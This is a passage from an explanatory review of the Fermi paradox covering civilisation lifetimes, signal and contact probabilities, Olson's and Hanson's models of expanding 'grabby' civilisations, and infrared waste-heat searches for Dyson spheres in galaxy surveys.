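Lifetime matters so much in this model because the front moves at a constant speed. In simple diffusion, where settlers wander at random, the radius grows only as the square root of time, so the volume reached in a lifetime L grows as L^(3/2). The number of civilisations also depends on L, so F rises as L^(5/2) for small spheres and as L² for large ones. For large spheres, cutting the lifetime from ten million years to one million would therefore reduce the coverage roughly 100-fold, compared with 3,300-fold for a front moving at constant speed.

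In Newman and Sagan's model, which Prantzos gives as the example of slower growth, the front also moves at a constant speed as long as the population grows, so the third and fourth powers of L still apply. The exception is zero population growth, where the radius can grow as slowly as the eighth root of time. F then rises only as about L^1.4, so it depends only slightly more strongly on lifetime than on the birth factors.

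### Signals that outlast their senders

A civilisation's signals keep travelling after it ends. *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* (Grimaldi, Marcy and colleagues, 2018) models how this affects the number of signals we could receive. A civilisation's first signal spreads outwards as a sphere at the speed of light, c. If the civilisation transmits for L years, its last signal follows L years behind at the same speed. The space between the two is a shell that keeps the same thickness, cL, as it grows. Only someone within the shell can detect the civilisation.

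In one example, a civilisation arises every 6,000 years and transmits for 10,000 years, so its signals form an expanding shell 10,000 light-years thick. About 18 of these shells are at least partly inside the Galaxy at any moment, but on average fewer than two of the 18 senders are still transmitting.

A shell of signals takes L years to pass Earth, however far away the sender was. If a new civilisation arises every τ years, an average of L/τ shells are crossing Earth at any time. This equals Drake's N, the number of civilisations transmitting now. In the example both are 1.7, and there is about a 19% chance that no signal is crossing Earth at a given moment.

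When L is much shorter than the 100,000 years that light takes to cross the Galaxy, many of the signals arriving here come from civilisations that have ended, and signals from many living ones have not reached us yet. Humanity's own radio signals have filled less than 0.001% of the Galaxy so far.

The number of signals crossing Earth is proportional to L, whereas the coverage by settlers depends on the third or fourth power of L, because a short life limits how far settlers get but not how far a signal travels. With one birth every 208,000 years and lifetimes of one million years, the settlement model gave a coverage of 0.03%. If the same civilisations transmitted throughout their lives, an average of about five signals would be crossing Earth.

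This assumes that civilisations transmit in all directions and that we could detect their signals from anywhere in the Galaxy. Grimaldi and colleagues point out that narrow beams sent in random directions would be much less likely to reach us. They leave out settlements and robotic probes, which could become the main source of signals.

### Why a reply is harder than a detection

Exchanging messages is more demanding because the sender must survive until the reply arrives. In *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, neighbouring civilisations can exchange messages only if their radio phase lasts roughly 10,000 years or more, even if every habitable planet produces a civilisation. *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks* (Tsumura, 2026) links two civilisations if light can travel between them within one lifetime, L. The average number of links per civilisation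 then rises as L³, as it does for large spheres of influence. If one civilisation arises every thousand years, the average reaches one link when the lifetime is about 13,600 years.

*Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks* (Tsumura, 2026) separates different kinds of contact by distinguishing the distance at which a receiver can detect a signal from the distance light travels in a civilisation's lifetime. Suppose every civilisation transmits for 10,000 years and we detect one d light-years away. Its signal left d years ago, at a random point in its life, so the chance that it is still transmitting is 1 − d/10,000, or zero if d is over 10,000.

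In a flat disc, the senders we could detect are on average two thirds of our detection range away. With a range of 1,000 light-years, a sender we detect therefore has a 93% chance of still transmitting. This falls to 33% for a range of 10,000 light-years and 8% for 20,000. A better telescope detects more civilisations, but a larger share of them no longer exist. Extending its range beyond half the distance light travels in a civilisation's lifetime adds no more civilisations that could receive our reply.

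Tsumura illustrates the difference with a galaxy where an average of 2.75 signals are passing each place at any time. If the detection range equals the distance light travels in a civilisation's lifetime, a civilisation hears an average of 5.5 others while it exists. Only 1.8 of them also hear it while they are active, and it can complete an exchange with 0.9.

### Contacts in simulated galaxies

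*Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations* (Lares, Funes and Gramajo, 2020) simulates this kind of contact with random birth times, positions and lifetimes. It starts with a simple case in which two civilisations are 100 light-years apart, each lasts 50 years, and the second arises 80 years after the first. The first civilisation's signals reach the second's location from year 100 to year 150. The second exists from year 80 to year 130, so it can receive them for 30 years. The first ends in year 50, before the second arises, so it never learns that the second existed.

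In the full simulations, civilisations arose in a ring around the centre of the Galaxy, between about 23,000 and 29,000 light-years out. Lares and colleagues varied the average time between births, the average lifetime and the detection range, from about 330 to 33,000 light-years. They ran 158,546 simulations covering 5,204 combinations of these values. They assumed that every civilisation transmitted in all directions and listened perfectly, so the results are upper limits.

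They conclude that contact is extremely unlikely unless the galaxy is densely populated with long-lived civilisations. At the largest detection range, with a new civilisation every 100 years and an average lifetime of 40,000 years, some civilisations heard more than 300 others. With fewer births and shorter lifetimes, many heard none.

The detection range matters at least as much. Tsumura shows that the number of others a civilisation hears during its life is, on average, twice the number active within its range at one time. If a new civilisation arises somewhere in the ring every thousand years and each lasts 5,000 years, five exist at a time. With a range of 330 light-years, only about one in 300 would ever hear another, but with a range of 33,000 light-years, each would hear about four.

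Lares and colleagues also conclude that the lifetime of civilisations matters more than their number. Tsumura's result doesn't support this for one-way contact, because the average number of civilisations heard depends on how many are active within range, whether that number is high because they last a long time or because they arise often. A longer lifetime makes each contact last longer, and it matters much more for replies than for one-way contact.

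In the densely populated simulations, a civilisation was most likely to make its first contact when it began to listen, because it could immediately hear every signal already passing and then had to wait for new ones. If signals last 10,000 years, another 65 years of listening adds less than 1% to the number available. Lares and colleagues suggest looking for new kinds of signal instead of listening for the same kind for many more years. Improving a telescope's range would also help, since either change could let us detect signals that are already here.

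Short-lived civilisations could also pass messages on. In Tsumura's simulations, a message could spread without limit if each civilisation had an average of about 1.1 to 1.5 active neighbours within detection range, for ranges up to the distance light travels in a civilisation's lifetime. If all the civilisations were born at the same time, this threshold would be about 4.5. Staggered lifetimes lower it because a new civilisation can pick up an old signal and has its whole life to repeat it. The simulations assume that every civilisation that receives a message retransmits it. If only one in ten did, the threshold would be roughly ten times higher.

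### Upper limits on lifetime

Besides their limit of 5,000 years, which assumes that a million habitable planets each produce one civilisation, Rahvar and Rouhani ask how long two civilisations would have to last for one to find the other. They take the distance between neighbours as 30,000/√N light-years. At 0.1c the journey takes

300,000/√N years,

or about 200,000 years when N is 2. They conclude that average lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are fully consistent with the absence of contact. Several civilisations could exist at once, but none would last long enough to discover another. They stress that these are upper limits and not predictions.

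The two limits rest on different assumptions. If a million planets each produce a civilisation that lasts 200,000 years, 40 civilisations exist at a time rather than two. Using the same number of planets for both calculations reduces the second limit to about 77,000 years. The speed of 0.1c also leaves no time for stops along the way. If the settlement front moved at 0.001c, the limit would be about 1.7 million years.

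Lifetimes between the two limits can explain why no civilisation has visited us, but not why we have found no signals. If civilisations last 50,000 years, Rahvar and Rouhani's figures imply that ten exist at a time. By Grimaldi and colleagues' result, an average of ten signals would then be crossing Earth, and the chance of none would be about one in 22,000. Such lifetimes therefore fit the lack of signals only if we couldn't have detected most civilisations so far, or if far fewer planets produce them than Rahvar and Rouhani assumed.

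### When should we expect silence?

*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) instead calculates the chance that we would have received a signal by now. In its model, a habitable planet moves between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "space age", in which a civilisation transmits and listens. Each stage lasts a random time with a given average, and a planet can also return to an earlier stage. We make contact if any planet within 500 light-years was in its space age at the right time for its signal to reach us during the 65 years we have been listening.

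In the first set of values, based loosely on Earth, life takes an average of 500 million years to begin, four billion to become intelligent and another million to reach the space age, which lasts 1,000 years. Each of the three stages after life begins has a 10% chance of ending in a setback that removes life or intelligence, though the risk is higher for primitive life around small stars. If 20% of stars have a habitable planet, the chance of contact is 23% within 500 light-years and 5.5% within 300.

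They then varied eight quantities at random: the average durations of the four stages, the three risks of a setback and the extra risk around small stars. They ran 100,000 combinations for each of several values of the share of stars with habitable planets. To save time, they added up the chances for individual planets. This gives an upper limit because it counts overlaps more than once, as the covered fraction F does. In the Earth-based example, it gives 27% instead of 23%.

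| Combinations included | Stars with a habitable planet | Median upper limit on the chance of contact |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 7% |
| All | 60% | 42% |
| Earth-like timing | 10% | 0.9% |
| Earth-like timing | 60% | 5.4% |
| Earth-like timing | 10–60% | 3.4% |

"Earth-like timing" means that a planet takes about 4.5 billion years to reach the space age, which then lasts 100 to 10,000 years on average. Spahn and Teufl regard silence as the expected outcome if the chance of contact is 5% or less. No combination met this standard if planets reached the space age in less than about a billion years, but some combinations met it even when the space age lasted 10,000 years. Spahn and Teufl conclude that if Earth is typical, there is probably no paradox.

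Spahn and Teufl's standard, which requires the chance of contact to be below 5%, is unusually strict. Even with a 23% chance of contact, the chance of silence is 77%, so silence would hardly be surprising. Tsumura rules out a scenario only if the chance of silence is below 5%. By that standard, many more of Spahn and Teufl's combinations would be consistent with what we observe.

The medians are less informative than they look because most of the results lie near 0% or 100%. They also depend on the ranges that Spahn and Teufl chose, in which the average space age never exceeds 10,000 years. If that average were 100,000 years in the Earth-based example, we would expect about 24 signals instead of 0.26, and contact would be almost certain.

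The result also depends heavily on the detection distance. If stars were evenly spread, doubling that distance to 1,000 light-years would include about eight times as many planets, and the 23% would rise to almost 90%. Spahn and Teufl think a range of less than ten light-years is more realistic for signals like our own radio leakage, and the figure would then be under 0.1%.

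## Expansion that continues beyond one galaxy

A civilisation that outlived the ones in Prantzos's model could settle its whole galaxy and then move on to others. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a ship travelling at half the speed of light would reach it in five million years. The physicist S. Jay Olson has modelled civilisations that spread like this and never decline. In *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, Olson (2018) argues that intergalactic ships need nearly the same technology as interstellar ones, and that a civilisation that wanted a whole galaxy's resources would probably want more.

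A stop of a given length slows the front much less between galaxies than between stars, because the voyages are so much longer. If settlers waited 100,000 years in each galaxy before launching towards the next, ships travelling at 0.5c would still advance the front at 0.49c over distances like that to Andromeda. But if they filled each galaxy first, which took 28 million years in the earlier example with slow ships, the front would advance at less than 0.08c. Olson's high speeds therefore require the first arrivals to send ships onwards promptly.

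### Olson's model

In Olson's model, civilisations appear at random places and times. Each one spreads in all directions at a speed v, a fixed fraction of the speed of light, and takes over every galaxy it reaches until it meets another civilisation. Olson assumes they all spread at the same speed because going faster becomes so much harder near the speed of light that they would all run into much the same practical limit. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* compares the process to a phase transition, such as boiling, in which bubbles form at random and grow until they fill the volume.

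To calculate how full the universe is, Olson uses a rate α, at which expanding civilisations arise in a given volume when conditions are most favourable. A second quantity, s, adds up the volume from which light could have reached a given place by now, over all the time in which civilisations could have arisen. An average of αs expanding civilisations could then have sent light to that place. Ships travel only a fraction v as far as light in the same time, so they cover v³ of the volume, and an average of αv³s civilisations could have sent ships there. If civilisations arise independently, the chance that none has arrived is

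g = e^(−αv³s),

which is also the unsettled share of the universe. It falls over time because s grows.

### Why fast expansion is hard to see

We can see an expanding civilisation only if its light has reached us and its front has not. If the front had arrived, settlers would have taken over our galaxy before we could evolve in an empty one. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the number we should expect to see:

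αs − αv³s = αs(1 − v³)

The factor 1 − v³ is 0.999 at 0.1c but only 0.27 at 0.9c. If a civilisation starts expanding a billion light-years away, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, a front moving at 0.1c reaches us nine billion years after the civilisation's first light, but one moving at 0.9c arrives only 110 million years after it. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also concludes that a search can succeed only in the short period between the arrival of the light and the arrival of the front.

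The middle columns of the table show the results if, at the peak rate, a region ten billion light-years on each side produces one expanding civilisation every billion years. With Olson's value for s, faster ships settle more of the universe, but less of the settlement is visible.

| Front speed | 1 − v³ | Share of universe settled now | Average number visible | Olson's upper limit on that average |
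|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.3 | 999 |
| 0.2c | 0.992 | 1% | 1.3 | 124 |
| 0.5c | 0.875 | 15% | 1.1 | 7 |
| 0.8c | 0.488 | 48% | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.9c | 0.271 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.37 |

The upper limit in the last column comes from our own existence. If α were very high, settlers would have taken nearly every galaxy long ago, and a civilisation like ours would have arisen very late compared with others. Olson sets the limit at α = 1/(v³s), the value at which the unsettled share of the universe is shrinking fastest. At this limit, settlers would occupy 63% of the universe, and we would be among the last 7–10% of civilisations to arise in untouched galaxies. The average number visible would be 1/v³ − 1.

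The actual number could be far lower, because α is uncertain by many powers of ten. If α were a hundredth of its limit, we would expect to see 0.07 civilisations expanding at 0.5c. Olson concludes that we should expect to see none unless expansion is fairly slow and α is close to its limit.

An earlier calculation by Olson covered 81 combinations of assumptions. In nearly all the plausible ones, the nearest visible civilisation that spans a galaxy was at a cosmological distance, meaning at least hundreds of millions of light-years away. In all 27 scenarios in *On the Visible Size and Geometry of Aggressively Expanding Civilizations* (Olson 2016), the median apparent size of the nearest expanding region was between 0.1% and 10% of the sky, or about 200 to 20,000 times the area of the full Moon. Astronomers would probably have to examine galaxies about a billion light-years away to find such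 a region.

A civilisation that filled its own galaxy and stopped would be much harder to find at that distance. Our existence is only weak evidence that such civilisations are rare, because they leave other galaxies empty. Olson assumes that they are no more common than civilisations that keep expanding. On that assumption, at most eight would be in view if the expanding ones travel at 0.5c. If a thousand civilisations stopped for every one that continued, the limit would be 8,000.

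### What our existence suggests

To estimate α rather than only set an upper limit on it, Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, compares two ways of reasoning from the fact that we exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, we treat ourselves as a random draw from a group of similar observers, called the reference class, and favour theories in which we are typical of that group. Under the self-indication assumption, we favour theories in which more observers in our exact situation exist.

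In Olson's model, the number of civilisations in our situation is proportional to α, since a higher α means more civilisations arise, and to e^(−αv³s), the share of the universe still empty. If every power of ten for α starts out equally likely, multiplying by these two factors gives an average α of 1/(v³s), the same as Olson's earlier upper limit. The expected number of visible civilisations is again 1/v³ − 1, but now as a best estimate. The chance that at least one is visible is 1 − v³, or 87.5% at 0.5c and 27% at 0.9c.

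These results don't depend on when planets formed or on how wide the initial range of α was. Olson sees this as both an advantage and a reason for suspicion, and thinks the self-indication assumption is the weakest part of the argument. In a well-known thought experiment, a "presumptuous philosopher" uses this assumption to keep betting on the theory with more observers, even as experimental evidence against it piles up.

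Under this assumption, expanding civilisations could still settle much of the universe even if astronomers surveyed the whole sky and found none. Olson's formula would then predict that about 95% of the universe will eventually be settled if fronts move at 0.5c, or 14% if they move at 0.1c.

The same reasoning is less encouraging about our own prospects. Olson and Ord find in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* that self-indication lowers estimates of both our chance of surviving to expand and the speed we could reach. This is because more civilisations like ours can arise if few of them expand or if they expand slowly. A survey that found nothing would partly reverse the effect, since slow expansion is easier to see.

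### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, build on Olson's work. They call civilisations "grabby" if they expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent other independent civilisations from arising there. Grabby civilisations never die out unless others displace them. The model has three parameters: the speed of expansion, and the power n and timescale k in

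chance that a grabby civilisation arises in a given region by time t = (t/k)ⁿ,

provided that no other has taken the region first.

The power n comes from the "hard steps" theory of evolution, which Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. A hard step is one that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If a step takes 100 billion years on average and the planet is habitable for five billion, the chance of completing it is about 5%. With n such steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all is proportional to the nth power of the available time, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Medical researchers use the same mathematics for cancers that need several rare mutations.

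On a planet that completes all the hard steps, each step tends to take about as long as the others, and about as long as the habitable time left afterwards, however much the steps differ in difficulty. Hanson and colleagues use this pattern to estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 steps, and about 1.1 billion habitable years remain, which suggests 3.9. They use six as a middle value and consider anything from three to 12 plausible.

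To fit the timescale k, Hanson and colleagues assume that our date is a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. They argue that this is reasonable even if we never become grabby, as long as we had some chance of doing so. They estimate the expansion speed from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. In one run, with fronts moving at half the speed of light and n = 6, at least three quarters of grabby civilisations could see another when they began. Since we see none, they conclude that the fronts probably move at more than half the speed of light.

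With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

The reason to believe in grabby civilisations is that we seem to have arrived early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some 2,000 times as long. If their planets stay habitable and life needs several hard steps, nearly all civilisations should arise on those planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we would be among the first 1% of civilisations for most of the values they tried. Even with a limit of ten billion years, six hard steps would put us in the first 11%. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival because once they fill the universe, no empty part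 is left where others could arise.

### What the model implies about quiet civilisations

Hanson and colleagues assume that each grabby civilisation starts out as a quiet one, and that only one quiet civilisation in R makes the change. Quiet civilisations can be common only if R is large, because the model has already fixed the number of grabby ones. If fronts move at nearly the speed of light, n is six and quiet civilisations last a million years, the approximate values are:

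| To expect one other quiet civilisation | R must be more than |
|---|---|
| Active at a time and place we could see, anywhere in the universe | 1,000 |
| In our galaxy at any time so far | 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10 million |

If quiet civilisations last only 10,000 years, the last figure rises to a billion. A high R would be bad news for us because it would mean almost no civilisation at our stage goes on to expand. Hanson and colleagues therefore argue that it is hard to be optimistic about both our own future and finding other civilisations nearby.

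The astronomer David Kipping interpreted them as predicting a one-in-10,000 chance that humanity will become grabby. Hanson's reply, *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, points out that they calculated the consequences of many values without choosing one. The conflict between the two kinds of optimism also depends on grabby civilisations existing. If intergalactic expansion is impossible, R has no limit and we can't use it to infer how common quiet civilisations are.

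### Are we really early?

The earliness argument depends on hard steps, but Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may not have been any. The Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex cells, animals and humans, and each may have evolved fairly quickly once conditions allowed. Humans would then have arrived "on time". A long-lived planet would have no great advantage over Earth, and the long future of small stars would not make the timing of our arrival surprising.

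Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that three to nine hard steps explain most of the timing of life on Earth reasonably well, or fewer if delays took up part of the time. This shows that hard steps are compatible with the evidence but doesn't show that they are necessary. Kipping also objects that the number of steps might differ between planets. Hanson answers that steps vary so widely in difficulty that one number would probably be much more likely than the others.

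Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) allowed for hard steps but still reached a different conclusion. With self-sampling, Cook found that we should be about 85% confident that we will never meet grabby civilisations. Self-sampling favours theories that make us typical, and in the simplest of these, planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable or there are few hard steps. If we were certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, grabby civilisations would become likely. With self-indication, Cook was almost certain that there will be many grabby civilisations in our future.

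Cook also argued that a deadline only partly explains why we are early. Suppose planets first became habitable five billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilisations fill the universe at 20 billion years. A planet that is habitable throughout has 15 billion years to produce a civilisation, about three times as long as Earth has. With six hard steps, its chance of doing so is 729 times Earth's, so we would still be unusual.

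One commenter on Cook's work pointed out that small stars also supply less energy, which leaves less living matter in which a rare step could happen. If energy matters as much as time, a planet that has ten times as long but receives a tenth of the energy has no advantage. Cook agreed that this would make the date of our appearance less surprising and so weaken the self-sampling case for grabby civilisations.

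Cook also objects that Hanson and colleagues use the time Earth has left to estimate the number of hard steps, and then ask how typical our date is. Hanson defended the calculation in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. Cook later conceded that there are other grounds for estimating the number of steps and that the original starting assumption had been naive, but still considered it an error to use both arguments together.

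The result also depends on whom we include in the reference class. Hanson and colleagues compare us with other civilisations at the time they begin. But if grabby civilisations fill the universe, nearly everyone who ever lives might belong to one. We would then be extraordinarily unusual among all observers, and grabby civilisations would make our situation more puzzling. We could avoid this by assuming that grabby civilisations consist of machines without experiences, but the model gives no reason to assume this. Comparing only beginnings is a reasonable way to study dates of origin, but it assumes that we had to find ourselves at the beginning of a civilisation.

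The speed estimate also assumes that we would notice a settled region, but Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might have been too subtle to notice so far. In that case, fronts could be slower, and astronomers might find their edges as large circular arcs across the sky. If machines expand as quietly as Ivliev expects, the lack of a visible front is also weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. We could still use the earliness argument to estimate how common such civilisations are, but not how fast they expand.

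### When two expanding civilisations meet

Seeing another civilisation would tell us something about how far we could expand. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. By the time we see a civilisation three billion light-years away begin to expand, its front has already been moving towards us for about three billion years, the time its light took to reach us.

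If both sides expand at 0.5c, then by Olson's formula we would be left with about 35% of the volume we could have settled alone. At 0.9c we would be left with about 6%. The volume left to us is nearly the same in both cases, because the first civilisation's longer reach cancels almost all of the gain from our own.

Two such neighbours could surround us, so that in every direction we would meet one of them before reaching the greatest distance our ships could otherwise cover. If both are three billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this happens when expansion fronts move faster than about 0.76c.

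### How far a civilisation can stay in touch

Even a civilisation that met no others could spread only so far, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Distant galaxies eventually recede so fast that nothing sent from here can reach them. *Percolation of 'Civilisation' in a Homogeneous Isotropic Universe* (2023) finds that this makes the time needed to settle a sufficiently large region infinite. Growth therefore no longer follows the logistic curve.

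Communication fails before settlement does. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, uses a budget of 16.6 billion light-years, the farthest that light leaving now could ever travel, measured by the present distances between galaxies. A voyage to a galaxy at distance R takes as long as light would take to cover R/v. If the settlers are to send n successive messages back and forth with the home galaxy, these use up nR more:

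R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years

The greatest distance for a given number of messages is therefore

Rₙ = 16.6v/(1 + nv) billion light-years.

Ships travelling at 0.5c can settle galaxies up to 8.3 billion light-years away, but settlers can get a message home only from galaxies within 5.5 billion light-years. Because volume depends on the cube of distance, the share of the final settled volume that can ever signal home is 1/(1 + v)³, where v is the ships' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This share falls to half when v = 2^(1/3) − 1, or about 0.26.

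| Front speed | Can send a message home | Can also receive a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 75% | 58% |
| 0.26c | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5c | 30% | 13% |
| 0.9c | 15% | 5% |
| Approaching c | 12.5% | 4% |

The expansion of the universe will eventually cut off contact with any galaxy that gravity doesn't bind to our own, so we could exchange only a limited number of messages with even the nearby ones. Olson calculates a limit of about 2,770 messages for NGC 300, about six million light-years away, and about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. There is no such limit within the Milky Way's own group of galaxies.

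Whether this would stop expansion depends on why the civilisation expands. If the purpose is to bring resources or information home, settlements that can never signal home are worthless, and a perfectly coordinated civilisation would stop at that boundary. But each settled galaxy might have its own reasons to settle the next. Olson points out that expansion would then continue even if the settlers' goals changed along the way. Hanson's model doesn't rely on central control either. In his Foresight Institute talk, *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, Hanson responds to a question about communication delays by saying that the word "civilization" in the model implies nothing about coherence or government.

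### If settled galaxies decline

Without central control, settlers could also die out in some galaxies while those in others kept expanding. Hanson and colleagues argue that local halts rarely stop expansion over very large distances, but they leave modelling the death of settled regions to future work. The settlement front could keep the same speed as long as settlers in enough newly settled galaxies launched ships before they declined.

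Suppose the front moves at 0.5c and each galaxy stays active for 100 million years after the front reaches it. After a billion years, the settled region has a radius of 500 million light-years, but only an outer shell 50 million light-years thick is still active. This shell contains 27% of the region's volume. If galaxies stay active for only ten million years, the active shell contains 3%.

Galaxies might also remain partly settled. A galaxy where settlement levelled off at 20% of the settleable systems would give off about a fifth as much waste heat as a fully settled one, if every settlement used the same amount of power. Waste heat would fade after the settlers died, but large changes to the stars could remain visible for much longer. A search for waste heat could therefore miss a region that still looked unusual in ordinary starlight.

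Decline would also weaken the selection effect that hides fast expanders. The factor 1 − v³ applies only if a civilisation like ours can't arise where a front has already passed. If earlier settlers died out and left Earth habitable, we could be inside their old territory. We would have to count every expanding civilisation whose light could have reached us, including those whose fronts had passed us. At 0.9c, that would be 3.7 times as many as the original formula gives. We might even see an old front moving away from us, with galaxies becoming active one after another on the side of the sky opposite its origin.

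## What searches have found

Astronomers could detect an expansion in any galaxy only if settlers sent out signals or changed the light of the stars they occupied. The hardest change to avoid would be heat, and several groups have looked for it around single stars and in whole galaxies. Others have listened for radio transmissions. Every candidate whose source astronomers have identified so far has been natural.

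### Why energy use ends as heat

Almost anything a civilisation does with energy eventually turns it into heat, as a computer does with electricity. A civilisation could store some energy, but not for long if it collected all the light of a star. In one week the Sun gives off enough energy to pull the Earth apart against its own gravity, and equipment that stored energy at that rate would soon melt.

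Jason Wright and colleagues wrote this as a budget in 2014 for their Ĝ project, short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology:

α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the starlight a civilisation collects, ε is energy it generates in other ways, γ is its waste heat, and ν is energy that leaves in another form, such as radio beams. All four are expressed as fractions of the available starlight. If ε and ν are small, the waste heat roughly equals the starlight collected.

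The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for this heat around stars. They now call any set of structures that catches a star's light a Dyson sphere, even if it is a loose swarm of satellites. A complete shell of radius r around a star of luminosity L warms up until it radiates as much as it absorbs, at a temperature T given by

L = 4πr²σT⁴,

where σ is a physical constant. A shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance would reach 394 kelvin, or about 120°C. An object at T kelvin shines most brightly at a wavelength of about 2,900/T micrometres, which is 7 micrometres for this shell and 0.5 for the Sun's surface. If the shell were 1.7 times as far out, it would be at 300 kelvin and shine most brightly near 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared.

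A colder shell would waste less energy. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T/T_star of the energy it absorbs into useful work, where T is the temperature at which it releases waste heat and T_star is the temperature of the star's surface. For a star like the Sun, that is 95% at 300 kelvin and 99.5% at 30 kelvin. But the colder shell would need 10,000 times the area to radiate its heat, so most searches assume temperatures between about 100 and 600 kelvin.

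### What a settled galaxy would look like

If settlers collected a quarter of a galaxy's starlight, the galaxy would be a quarter fainter in visible light and correspondingly brighter in the infrared. Interstellar dust has much the same effect, because it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as heat. A galaxy with nearly every star enclosed would be easier to recognise, because it would be almost dark in visible light while its mass and rotation would be unchanged.

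While a settlement front is crossing a galaxy, one region might look dim and the rest normal. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage lasts only 1 to 100 million years. It concludes that we are unlikely to catch a galaxy at this stage, because nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or fully settled. The estimate applies only to the front, however, and a galaxy in which new settlements balance dying ones could remain partly settled for billions of years.

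The share of stars settled can also differ greatly from the share of starlight collected. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, while faint red dwarfs are far more numerous and last longest. Suppose settlers enclosed every red dwarf in the Milky Way, which make up 73% of its stars. If these average 1% of the Sun's luminosity, the settlers would collect only about 2% of the Galaxy's light.

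If the settlers died out, their collectors would go on absorbing light and giving off heat until collisions broke them up and the debris dispersed. After that, the galaxy would look as if it had never been settled, unless the settlers had altered the stars themselves.

### Searches of whole galaxies

One way to find enclosed stars is to look for galaxies that are too faint for their mass. Disc galaxies that rotate faster tend to be brighter, a pattern called the Tully–Fisher relation. Enclosing the stars would dim a galaxy without slowing its rotation. In 1999, James Annis checked 57 disc galaxies against this relation and found no clear exceptions. His similar test of 106 elliptical galaxies also found none.

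Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2015), in *Extragalactic SETI*, repeated the test on 1,359 disc galaxies, looking for any with a quarter or less of the expected brightness. They found eleven, but four belonged to groups whose estimated distances were probably wrong. They examined the shapes and infrared light of the other seven and found no strong candidates.

The test could miss some settled galaxies, depending on how settlement spreads. Discs that had lost more than about 90% of their light would not have been in the catalogue. Zackrisson and colleagues also estimated each galaxy's tilt from its visible shape. If settlers had dimmed mainly the centre of a tilted disc, it could look flatter than it is, which would partly hide the missing light. They estimated each galaxy's distance from the brightness of its neighbours, so if settlers had spread to the neighbours and dimmed them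 too, the whole group would seem farther away rather than dimmed.

Searching for waste heat avoids these problems. NASA's WISE space telescope mapped the whole sky in 2010 at four infrared wavelengths, including 12 and 22 micrometres. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) used the WISE data to survey the roughly 100,000 galaxies that appeared large enough for the telescope to resolve. It lists the 563 reddest objects that remained after the catalogue was filtered and the images were checked by eye. No galaxy was re-emitting more than 85% of its starlight as mid-infrared heat. Fifty were bright enough in the mid-infrared to be re-emitting more than 50%, but these include well-known dusty galaxies such as Arp 220, and the survey couldn't distinguish heat given off by dust from heat given off by technology.

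Two studies from 2026 reach much lower levels. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) took the total light from each of 19,617 galaxies at 12 or 22 micrometres, added a margin for error, and treated the result as the most that could be waste heat. For waste heat at 300 kelvin, the limit for a typical galaxy was 540 million times the Sun's output. That is 1.8% of the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way, which they take to be as bright as 30 billion Suns.

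Curtis and colleagues object that this method can only set limits and could never pick out a candidate. They also point out that Huang and colleagues removed every galaxy with the infrared colours of intense star formation or an active nucleus (a central black hole heating the dust around it). A galaxy full of Dyson spheres could have the same colours. Huang and colleagues had already found that putting those galaxies back hardly changes their limits, but that calculation still assumes that none of them is a detection, so it doesn't answer the objection.

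Curtis and colleagues examined only 129 galaxies, but in much more detail. They measured each galaxy's brightness at up to 24 wavelengths, from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared, and fitted models of its stars, dust and active nucleus, both with and without Dyson spheres. Dyson spheres would dim the starlight and add heat, so the model had to fit both changes.

The study tested its sensitivity by adding simulated waste heat to the data at ten levels. The heat was detected in half of the elliptical galaxies when it reached 4–5% of the starlight. In spirals, which have more dust, it had to reach about 20%. In the original data, no galaxy was fitted better by a model with Dyson spheres than by one without. In 29 galaxies with little star formation and no dominant active nucleus, the typical upper limit on waste heat was 0.3% of the starlight. These limits apply only to structures warmer than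 100 kelvin.

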